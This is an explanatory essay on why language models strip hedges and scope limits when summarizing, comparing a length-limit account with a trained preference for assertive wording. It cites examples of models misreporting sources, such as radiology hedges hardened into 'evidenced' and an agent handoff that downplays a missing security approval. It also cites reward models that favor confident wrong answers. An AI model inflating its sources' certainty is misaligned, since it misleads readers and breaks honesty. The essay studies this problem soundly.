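# Why language models drop caveats: length limits or a trained preference for assertive answers

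## What is a lost caveat, and what are the two explanations?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, and many people now use them to summarize, simplify or reword other people's writing. The new version often sounds more certain than the original. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports and fed each paraphrase back in for another round, up to five times. A radiologist had written that an opacity, meaning a pale patch on the image, "could represent an early pneumonia". One rewrite had "infiltrates are suggested by" (an infiltrate is material such as fluid or pus in the lung tissue), and a later one had "infiltration is evidenced by", although there had been no new X-ray.

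A doctor who doubts the word "evidenced" can pull up the original report, but software often can't. In systems built from several AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps, one agent's written output becomes the next one's input. At this handoff, the receiving agent may get nothing else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that if an agent writes down only the option it picked, a near tie between two options looks the same as a confident choice.

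The loss has two main explanations. The first is that length limits force a summary to leave something out, and caveats are easy to cut. The second is that human or AI judges may have rewarded confident, clean prose during training.

### Kinds of caveat and ways to lose them

A caveat is any wording that limits a claim. The most familiar kind is the hedge, a word or phrase such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly" that lowers the certainty a claim expresses. In one of the scientific findings that Belem and colleagues used, the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" significant in how doctors choose antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote that the choice "is heavily influenced" by both.

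A summary can keep every hedge and still lose its scope qualifiers, the words that limit whom or what a claim covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts behind them. One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote doesn't mention safety.

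They sort such losses by grammar. A finding about a specified group can become a generic, which is a statement about a whole category, like "parental warmth is protective". A past-tense result about one sample can become a present-tense general claim, as when coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes coffee that "does not significantly increase" them. A description can also become advice. The shift to generics was the most common. The broadened claims often still contained a "may" or a "suggests", so counting only hedges would have missed them.

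Stated limitations are another kind of caveat that can be lost. Kim (2026), in *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing*, had Claude models add a sentence to a manuscript about simulations of how a porous material takes up water. Twelve reasonable choices of settings gave answers that differed by a factor of about eighty, and the manuscript reported one of them. When the instructions assigned the detailed comparison to the research group's repository, Claude Sonnet 5 typically named the reported setting, pointed readers to the repository, and left out that the predictions disagreed. Such a sentence is accurate, and the caveat usually still existed in a file, but a reader of the manuscript may never open that file.

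The last kind is a note that something is unconfirmed or unfinished. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a workflow in which a reviewing agent notes that a document lacks the security approval it needs to be sent outside the company. The handoff still mentions the approval, but as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Sun and colleagues distinguish between preserving information and preserving its power to stop an action, and in this workflow the handoff preserved only the information.

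These cases suggest that a caveat can be lost through simple deletion or through replacement with stronger wording. Deletion occurs in another chain from the chest X-rays, where "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Replacement can happen even when the source has no hedge. Where a paper had "We show that" a single meal had a long-lasting impact, a Gemini model from Google wrote that the analysis "proves" it. The pneumonia sentence is also an example of replacement, because the verb linking the image to a diagnosis keeps getting stronger. Replacement, unlike deletion, doesn't necessarily shorten the text. Both count as certainty inflation when the rewritten claim sounds surer than its source. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

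When a hedge is deleted, readers treat the answer as if it expressed certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and also when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

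### Truth, calibration and fidelity to the source

The question of lost caveats is about fidelity, meaning whether a rewritten text keeps the certainty of its source. Fidelity is easy to confuse with whether a claim is true, and with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

If the patient with the opacity did have pneumonia, "evidenced" would be closer to the truth than "could represent", but it would still misreport the radiologist, who did not know. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken paper repeats both its mistake and its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore judged summaries against the source text and did not assess whether the source's conclusions were justified. They accept that broad, simple statements have a place in explaining science to the public, but they object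 when a user asks only for a summary and gets a wider claim than the one in the text.

Calibration is harder to distinguish from caveat loss, because research on it also studies hedges. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked models factual questions, then repeated each question 20 times and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered decisively even where their repeated answers conflicted. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses words like "perhaps" consistently, but to express a different level of confidence than people do. Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the confidence behind a given phrase was fairly stable within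 one task but varied between tasks.

Those experiments test a model's uncertainty about its own answers. In a summary, the uncertainty is someone else's and is already stated in the source, so even a badly calibrated model could in principle preserve it. To check whether models strengthen claims they already accept, Belem and colleagues asked them for their view of each scientific finding in the study. The answers had no meaningful correlation with the direction and size of the change in certainty when the models paraphrased the findings (about −0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1).

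### The stages of training

Saying that training causes lost caveats is vague unless we specify which stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict how a text continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. A base model has learned the phrasing of newspapers, journals and everything else in its data. It can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions.

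Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers that people have written to sample requests. Imitation has limits. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some qualities, such as tone, are hard to define with a single correct response.

Preference training avoids the difficulty by asking people to compare answers. In the standard version, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the language model produces several answers to one request, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A comparison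 records which answer was preferred but may not record how strongly, so a slight preference for crisp prose could count as much as a strong objection to an error.

The comparisons used in preference training don't always record what people prefer. An AI judge may stand in for people and may pass on its own biases. A popular method called direct preference optimization learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. For OLMo 3, an openly documented model, nearly half of the comparisons involved no judge and instead labeled a larger model's answer "preferred" and a much smaller model's answer "rejected", according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

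Another stage is reinforcement learning on checked answers, in which a program tests whether a math solution is right or code works, and the model learns from the result. OLMo 3 went through imitation, preference training and checked answers in that order, but some developers skip preference training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2 went from imitation to checked answers with no reward model because every task in its data allowed a clear-cut automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the omission as common for models meant for reasoning and agent work. We therefore cannot assume that every model now in use has had the same amount of preference training, although a developer who skips the step may be starting from a model that has already been through it elsewhere.

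### The explanations

The compression explanation is that models drop caveats to save words. A summary has to be shorter than its source, often because the user has set a word budget, a maximum length for the output. A summary that leaves out the main finding has failed, but one that leaves out "may" or "in 62 adults" still reads as a summary of the same paper. Belem and colleagues describe the mechanism similarly, with the core proposition surviving the loss of its qualifying words and sounding more certain as a result. This explanation doesn't require a flaw in the training or a preference for confident answers. A conscientious human editor with room for 25 words would face the same choice and might well make the same cuts.

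On the preference explanation, models learn to drop caveats from human ratings, so they should do it whether or not space is short. Suppose a rater compares two summaries of an article, one smooth and definite, the other noting that the sample was small and the effect uncertain. The rater may pick the first simply because it is nicer to read. Over many thousands of such choices, the reward model learns to score hedged wording lower, and the language model learns to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues traced overconfident answers to this stage of training and found that the people who had compared the texts were biased against expressions of uncertainty. But their models were answering questions, and as Belem and colleagues point out, the finding does not establish the same cause for rewriting. Peters and Chin-Yee extend the idea to summaries of science, conjecturing that raters may favour confident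 and broadly applicable answers and that models may learn to give them.

A third possible explanation is that models imitate kinds of human writing that drop hedges. Science journalism tends towards confident, attention-grabbing statements, whereas academic papers normally hedge and radiologists have established conventions for expressing degrees of uncertainty. A model that learned these styles in pretraining might use whichever one seems to fit the task, regardless of how certain the source's claims were. When Belem and colleagues asked for a sentence in the style of *The New York Times*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that". Peters and Chin-Yee suspect something similar, and compare it to the way models pick up gender or racial bias from their training texts. If they are right, the base model already has part of the habit before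 preference training begins.

These explanations can all be true at once. Pretraining could supply the phrase "scientists have discovered", preference training could make it more frequent, and a tight word limit could then lead the model to drop any remaining hedge. Imitation and preference also overlap a little, because the raters presumably learned what a good summary sounds like from the same newspapers.

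## What does each explanation predict?

Every explanation can account for a missing "may", so we can't determine which is right by collecting more examples of lost caveats. We need situations where the explanations predict different summaries. A simple model of what a summarizer does helps us find them.

### A value and a cost for every item

Researchers wrote summarizing programs long before large language models existed, and many of those programs treated the job like packing a bag. McDonald (2007), in *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization*, compared it to the knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. In a summary, an item's value is its relevance and its weight is its length. (McDonald also subtracted points for repetition, which we can ignore here.)

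Suppose a source contains a number of items, such as a finding, a hedge and a sample size. Item *i* has a value *vᵢ* and costs *cᵢ* words. The summarizer picks the items with the highest total value that fit the word budget *B*:

maximize Σ *vᵢ*, subject to Σ *cᵢ* ≤ *B*

On the compression explanation, no item has a negative value, but caveats have little value per word. Not everything fits, so the summarizer drops the items worth least per word. *RECON* (2025), a paper about a search agent that condenses the documents it finds, calls the trade-off between conciseness and fidelity "fundamental to abstractive compression" (shortening a text by rewriting it). The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for summarizing in which every concept has a weight of zero or more. With such weights, a summarizer never gains by leaving something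 out, and given enough room it can keep everything.

The preference explanation predicts that models will drop caveats even when they have room to include them, because training favors answers without caveats. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) similarly describes earlier research as finding that models put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty, and therefore hedge little.

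A single procedure can produce both kinds of loss. The algorithm in *Large-Margin Learning of Submodular Summarization Methods* (2011) builds a summary one sentence at a time. At each step, it finds the sentence that adds most to the score relative to its length, and includes it only if it fits the remaining space and doesn't lower the score. A caveat can therefore be left out because it is too long or because it would lower the score.

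It helps to split a caveat's value into its usefulness to the reader, *u*, and a penalty for sounding unsure, *p*. We also need a price for each word, λ, which is roughly the value per word of the best item that didn't fit. The summarizer then drops a caveat when

*u* − *p* < λ*c*

With room to spare, nothing is competing for the space and λ is zero. On the compression explanation *p* is zero too, and caveats go only because λ*c* is large. On the preference explanation *p* is greater than *u*, so caveats go even when words are free. (The rule is approximate, because a summarizer can't include half an item.)

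In an intermediate case, the penalty for including a caveat is smaller than the caveat's usefulness. The model then keeps the caveat when the summary has enough room, but as space runs out, it drops the caveat before an equally useful detail. Anyone who looked only at short summaries would attribute the omission to the word limit and miss the penalty.

### An example with eight words

The sentence "In 62 adults, the drug may reduce relapse" has eight words. The bare claim, "drug reduces relapse", takes three of them. Adding "the" or "may" costs one word each, and adding "in 62 adults" costs three. Let the claim be worth 10 points, "the" 3, "may" 2 and "in 62 adults" 1. For the preference explanation, change "may" to −2 and "in 62 adults" to −1. The numbers are invented, but they make the difference visible:

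| Word budget | Compression explanation | Preference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The drug reduces relapse | The drug reduces relapse |
| 5 to 7 | The drug may reduce relapse | The drug reduces relapse |
| 8 or more | In 62 adults, the drug may reduce relapse | The drug reduces relapse |

With a four-word limit, both explanations predict the same output, so a very short summary is poor evidence for either. Their predictions differ only as the limit grows.

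The summarizer could have kept the hedge within the four-word limit by writing "Drug may reduce relapse." The claim took three words, and the summarizer used the fourth for "the" because "the" was worth 3 points and "may" only 2. If those values had been swapped, the summary would have kept its hedge and read like a headline. So even under a very tight, fixed length limit, the writer still has to choose between smoother prose and a more faithful claim.

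Deleting hedges also shortens a text very little. Belem and colleagues counted words and phrases such as "may", "possible" and "suggest" in their source texts, and found about 1.5 per 100 words in the scientific findings and 4.8 in the X-ray reports. Deleting every hedge would therefore barely help someone cut 100 words of scientific findings to 50. If the compression explanation is right, a one-word hedge should be among the last things a model cuts, unless the hedge's value is close to zero.

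Stated limitations take up more space than hedges such as "may". For example, "The trial had no placebo group, and a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final assessment" has 18 words and would fill most of a 25-word summary. A model could drop it to save space even if it is much more useful than a "may". The compression explanation is therefore more plausible for long limitations than for short hedges.

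Summarizers often cut whole phrases, which complicates the predictions because a caveat may be inside one. Gillick and Favre (2009), in *A Scalable Global Model for Summarization*, built a program that could shorten sentences by removing grammatically optional parts. In one news story, a magazine quoted Wim Duisenberg, the head of the European Central Bank, as saying that "a number of" countries were already planning to hold the euro in their reserves. One permitted version begins "Countries are planning to hold the euro", without "a number of" and without Duisenberg. This version makes a broader claim and gives no source, although the program had no preference training.

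The scoring still favored widely reported content, though. In the main experiment, Gillick and Favre scored each pair of neighboring words by how many of the ten articles on a topic contained it, and ignored pairs that appeared in fewer than three. This is a sensible way to find the main story, but a caveat that only one reporter mentioned added nothing to a summary's score.

### How much must go, and what

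Information theory has a general version of this point. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon asked how much information a sender has to transmit if the receiver will accept an imperfect copy. He scored imperfection with a function that measures "how undesirable it is" to receive one message when the sender transmitted another. The rate for a given quality is the least information that any system could transmit while keeping the average score at that level.

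This was the start of rate-distortion theory. In a later paper, *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959), Shannon treated the rate as a function of the distortion that we are willing to accept. In modern notation:

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*;*Y*), over all ways of producing *Y* from *X* with average *d*(*X*,*Y*) ≤ *D*

Here *X* is the source and *Y* is the output. The distortion measure *d* gives the harm done by each possible substitution, and *D* is the average harm we accept. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the mutual information, the number of bits the output provides about the source. No system can keep the average distortion at or below *D* with fewer than *R*(*D*) bits.

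Suppose a drug study has four equally likely outcomes: the drug works or it doesn't, and the researchers are sure or unsure. Reporting both facts takes two bits, but our summary has room for one. If the distortion measure counts only mistakes about whether the drug works, the best summary reports whether it works and leaves out how sure the researchers are. If the measure counts only mistakes about certainty, the best summary reports whether the researchers are sure and leaves out whether the drug works. Both summaries get a perfect score with one bit, so *R*(0) is one bit in each case. If both kinds of mistake count, *R*(0) is two bits and no one-bit summary can be perfect. The theory gives the amount that a one-bit summary must lose, but what it loses depends on the distortion measure.

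Shannon noted that the rate depends on the chosen measure as well as on the source. The measure can penalize turning "may reduce" into "reduces" more than the reverse, which is probably what a doctor or drug regulator would want.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapted the theory to summaries. In Shannon's setting, the compressed message can be an unreadable code because the receiver will decode it. People read a summary as it is, so Arda and Yener applied both the length limit and the distortion measure to the summary itself. In their small example, which has four equally likely texts of four characters each, the lowest average distortion was 0.75 with a limit of one character, 0.25 with two and zero with three. A longer limit allows less distortion, but these figures come from a table of penalties made up for the example.

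Someone has to choose the penalties for real text, and Arda and Yener describe this choice as an open research problem. They used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Losing a hedge may barely change this distance. Belem and colleagues found that the embeddings of rewritten sentences stayed similar to those of their sources over repeated rewrites, even though the expressed certainty had often changed.

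Other measures treat caveats differently. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) uses the percentage of questions about a document that a summary leaves unanswered, so omitting a sample size matters only if someone wrote a question about it. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) extends the theory to measures that forbid certain outputs by making their distortion infinite. A company could forbid summaries that omit a note about a missing security approval in this way, and then no saving in words would justify leaving the note out.

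The claim that qualifiers are easy to cut assumes that losing them does little harm, since cutting a word like "may" saves almost no space. A language model learns what counts as little harm in training, whether from human summaries or from ratings. The compression explanation therefore also depends on training, to account for the low value the model gives to caveats. The two explanations disagree about whether a model drops caveats only when space is short.

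### Five tests

Researchers can test the two explanations by holding length fixed, either by asking for a paraphrase instead of a summary or by looking only at outputs about as long as their sources. Belem and colleagues did both, and in one analysis kept only outputs within one word of the source's length. If length limits alone explain the dropped caveats, models should keep most hedges, and the remaining errors should lower certainty about as often as they raise it. The preference explanation predicts that certainty will still tend to rise.

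However, an output as long as its source may still have had no room for the hedge. In the four-word example, an article took the hedge's place. Similarly, a model that opens a news-style sentence with "Scientists have discovered that" may cut something else to keep the sentence short, and the prompts in this experiment allowed only one sentence. Letting the output run longer than the source would make the test cleaner. A sentence full of hedges also can't become much less certain, so even random errors would tend to make it more certain. A fair test therefore also needs sentences that start out confident, to show whether models weaken those as often as they strengthen the hedged ones.

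Researchers can also **raise the length limit**, for example by requesting summaries of one article in at most 25, 50, 100 and 200 words. If the compression explanation is right, caveats should return as the limit rises, with one-word hedges first and long limitations later, until nearly all of them are included. If the model has learned to prefer assertive answers, the number of caveats should level off well below that. A weak preference would only delay their return, so the longest summaries are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart.

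The biggest problem with this test is that training may itself teach brevity, so a model may stop far below the word limit. In the formula above, training would have raised λ, the penalty for each word, and left *p* at zero. Caveats would then disappear even from summaries with plenty of unused space, as the preference explanation predicts, although the model had learned nothing about hedges.

Models differ in how much they write when asked to be brief. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), three models summarized 100 news articles under the instruction "Briefly describe what this news is about." GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen-3.5 133 and Gemini-3 146. If GPT-4.1 also kept fewer caveats, that alone wouldn't show whether it had a trained preference for assertive answers or simply wrote less.

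McDonald had a related problem. When most items had negative scores, the programs returned summaries much shorter than the limit, so McDonald set a minimum length as well as a maximum. This would also help with language models, but a model that has to fill space may add generic warnings, so only caveats that were in the source should count.

A third test is to **compare caveats with other details of the same length**. A report of a drug trial might include the phrases "in 62 adults" and "at two hospitals", which are both three words long. If they are equally useful, the compression explanation predicts that summaries will drop them equally often, while the preference explanation predicts that summaries will drop the caveat, "in 62 adults", more often. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares each way of shortening a text with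 random deletion to the same length, and the same baseline would work for caveats. If a summary keeps a quarter of its source, random deletion would keep about a quarter of the caveats. A much lower rate would mean that chance alone doesn't explain the losses.

It still wouldn't show that the model had a bias against caveats, because the caveats might have been less useful. Usefulness is hard to hold equal because it depends on what the reader needs. Someone who asks what a trial found may not care about the sample size, but someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug does. On one set of reading questions, Yao and colleagues found that keeping the sentences needed for the current question helped with that question, but for later questions it did no detectably better than deleting sentences at random. People could rate the importance of each detail in advance, but if they undervalue caveats,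 their ratings would hide the preference that the test is meant to detect.

Grammar is another confound when the caveat is a single word. LLMLingua-2, one of the programs in the same study, shortens text by deleting individual words, and it deletes function words such as "the" and "of" first. "May" is also a function word, so a program like this could remove it without any preference for certainty. A fair test would compare how often "may" is dropped with how often other function words are.

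The tests so far mostly concern deletion, but researchers should also look for strengthened wording. Changing "suggests" to "proves" saves no words, and changing "may reduce" to "has been shown to reduce" adds three, so the compression explanation gives no reason for either change. The preference explanation does, because on that account judges rewarded stronger wording.

Some stronger phrases are shorter, such as "shows that" in place of "provides evidence that", so researchers have to count the words each replacement saves. The instructions can also force replacements. For the scientific findings, Belem and colleagues told models to avoid copying phrases from the source, and a model that can't reuse "suggests" has to find another verb, which may not express quite the same certainty. Such errors should make some claims stronger and others weaker, so a lean towards stronger wording is much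 more useful evidence than the number of changed verbs.

A small lean toward stronger wording is hard to measure because people disagree about which wording is stronger. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs of texts, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We also can't tell from stronger wording whether preference training or imitation caused it, since a model could have learned to write "proves" from newspapers.

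To separate the effects of imitation and preference training, researchers have to change the training and hold the task fixed. They could save versions of one model before and after preference training and have each summarize the same texts. The base model should already strengthen claims if imitation is responsible, while the change should appear mainly after preference training if that is the cause. The compression explanation predicts no difference between versions whose summaries are the same length.

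This comparison is difficult because base models may need a few sample summaries in the prompt to do the task, and those samples can influence how much the models hedge. Later training can also make a model better at following an instruction to preserve the meaning, which could hide a growing preference for confident wording.

Brevity is again the most serious confound. If the judges liked shorter answers, preference training would shorten the summaries, and caveats would be lost along with other details. A large loss of caveats would then appear during preference training, as the preference explanation predicts, even if no judge had ever objected to a hedge. Comparing summaries of equal length from before and after preference training would help separate the two explanations. If the later summaries still contain fewer caveats, the training probably taught the model to prefer assertive wording;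 otherwise, it probably taught brevity. A more convincing experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary comparisons and one on comparisons in which the preferred answers are no shorter on average than the rejected ones, and test whether the second copy still drops caveats.

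## Does preference training reward assertive wording?

Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, the people comparing them for preference training pick the one without "may" 60% of the time. They don't object to hedges and might not even notice them. Under the standard formulas of preference training, this slight preference could still remove most of a model's hedges.

### How a small lean grows

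The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual setup, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a judge picks one answer over the other:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. That probability is σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a larger gap gives a higher probability. Developers train the reward model to fit the judges' recorded choices as closely as possible. If the assertive version wins 60% of the time, the best fit has σ(gap) = 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

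Next, the developers tune the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. A number called β sets the price of moving, and a small β allows large changes. Take the simplest case, in which the model writes either a hedged version H, with probability *h*, or an assertive version A. Its starting probability of hedging is *h*₀. Tuning then maximizes

*h* *r*(H) + (1 − *h*) *r*(A) − β [*h* ln(*h*/*h*₀) + (1 − *h*) ln((1 − *h*)/(1 − *h*₀))]

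The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives

*h*/(1 − *h*) = *h*₀/(1 − *h*₀) × exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(H)]/β)

The same holds for any number of possible answers: at the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(*r*/β).

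For example, a model that hedges 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, in favor of hedging. With β = 0.1, the value *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) used to tune language models on preferences, the exponent is about −4.05. This divides the odds by 58, to 0.04, so the tuned model hedges about 4% of the time.

Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the gap by ten, so the judges' odds of 1.5 become 1.5 to the tenth power. It is as if the assertive version had won the same comparison ten times in a row. The table gives the share of hedged answers after tuning, for a model that started at 70%:

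| How often judges pick the assertive version | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 52% | 68% | 67% | 51% |
| 55% | 66% | 61% | 24% |
| 60% | 61% | 51% | 4% |

Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, has the same optimum. It applies the formula in reverse, treating β times the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability) as an answer's reward.

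These figures describe the result of training to the optimum, and real training may stop earlier. They also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. And they assume that judges have the same preference on every request, which is doubtful.

Judges who like short answers could produce the same gap as judges who dislike doubt, so the gap doesn't show why judges prefer answers without the caveat. In the earlier rule for dropping a caveat, the gap corresponds to *p* + λ*c* − *u*, where *p* is the penalty for sounding unsure, λ*c* is the penalty for the extra words, and *u* is the caveat's usefulness as the judges see it.

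### What do judges choose?

Zhou and colleagues checked whether judges favored assertive wording in four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In head-to-head comparisons, judges picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If we take that to mean 45.5 wins against 54.5, the reward gap is 0.18, and by the formula, training with β at 0.1 would reduce a model's share of hedged answers from 70% to about 28%.

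One of the four collections consists of comparisons between summaries, the case that matters here. But the published figures pool all four, so we can't tell whether the people who compared summaries had the same preference.

Judges may also have rejected hedged answers because the answers were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine chat models, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A judge who cared only about correctness would then reject hedged answers more often. The reward model could still learn to penalize hedges, because a hedge is an easy sign of a probable mistake. That penalty makes some sense for quiz answers but would be harmful in summaries, where keeping the source's "may" is not a sign of a mistake.

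In the same data, the judges did not prefer emphatic wording either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and the judges favored plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. That preference fits the deletion of a "may" quite well, but it fits the change from "We show that" to "proves" poorly, because "We show that" was already plain.

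AI judges may also prefer assertive wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, using a program to make small edits to rewritten versions of each paper. It reports that adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three reviewing models. This test is closer to summarizing than a quiz is, because the hedges qualified a paper's claims rather than the model's own answer. However, adding boosters (words such as "clearly") to a heavily hedged version also lowered the scores. The program inserted words into finished sentences by rule, which can make them clumsy or inconsistent, and the models may have marked the papers down for that.

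### Which answers do reward models score higher?

Real answers that differ in hedging often also differ in accuracy, length and much else. To isolate the effect of hedging, researchers can change only the wording of an answer and compare the scores a reward model gives each version.

Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, which was trained on those four collections. They had it score responses to questions about capital cities, varying the opening phrase. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a probability of more than 99% that the plain response is preferred, although the human judges' preference had been only slight. One reason may be that the test responses differed in little besides the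 opening phrase, so nothing else could offset the penalty for hedging.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence as numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models and made two copies of each answer. One copy had an added line stating high confidence, with a random value from 7 to 10, and the other stated low confidence, with a random value from 0 to 3. Both reward models in their main test consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair.

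*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. It covers the OpenAssistant reward model and four much newer ones, including the leader on a standard ranking at the time. The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is X", and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

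Fein and colleagues argue that a sound reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, the hedged correct answer second, the hedged wrong answer third and the direct wrong answer last. Hedging makes a correct answer slightly worse but improves a wrong one. The five models didn't follow this order. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct.

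The reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases. One exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

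The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues checked this because the penalty might reflect knowledge, since a hedge is less necessary when the model can identify the answer as correct. They separated the questions on which each model ranked the plain answers correctly from those on which it didn't. For the academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second.

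The next step was to remove the penalty. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, *h*, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers, averaged those for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction, *d*, that represents hedging inside the model. They then subtracted the part of every list that lies along it:

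*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*) *d*

The reward model computes its score from *h*′ as before, with no retraining. The average penalty for a hedged correct answer almost disappeared. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores also began to reflect how accurately it ranked answers. On the academic questions, it now scored the direct version higher 65% of the time where it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% of the time where it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

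Given that last figure, the penalty on hedges seems fairly separate from the model's judgment of quality, much like the penalty *p* in the earlier formula. If the penalty had been part of that judgment, removing it should have made the judgment worse.

The bias hasn't faded as reward models have improved. Hedging lowered the accuracy of the OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested, by 9.4 points, and that of the four newer models by 22.6 to 30.6 points. The older model lost less partly because it scored close to chance on some of these questions and so had little accuracy to lose. But it also favored direct over hedged wording less consistently.

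A reward model can penalize low confidence without directly penalizing hedged wording. In *Beyond Correctness*, He, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for science, mathematics and logic that treats some correct answers as bad examples because they are "low-confidence". They counted an answer as low-confidence if it came up in fewer than half of the repeated attempts at the same question, however it was worded. They did this to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. Such training might discourage hedges indirectly, if shaky reasoning tends to contain more of them, but He and colleagues didn't measure that.

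### Could brevity be the trained preference?

Hedges add words, so a reward model that penalizes long answers would also penalize hedged ones. Older reward models had the opposite fault and scored long answers too highly. Developers have since curated their training data to prevent this, and Fein and colleagues found signs that some developers overcorrected, producing reward models that penalize length.

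They took math problems and compared a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171. Then they had a language model pad the correct solution to about 477 words without changing the answer, and repeated the comparison. A reward model that judged only correctness would do equally well both times. The table sets the results beside those for hedging. Each figure is the change in accuracy at picking the correct answer, in percentage points:

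| Reward model | Correct answer hedged | Hedged, after removing the direction | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | −9.4 | +3.6 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −30.6 | +1.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −23.1 | −1.8 | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | −22.6 | −0.5 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −27.1 | −0.8 | −7.5 |

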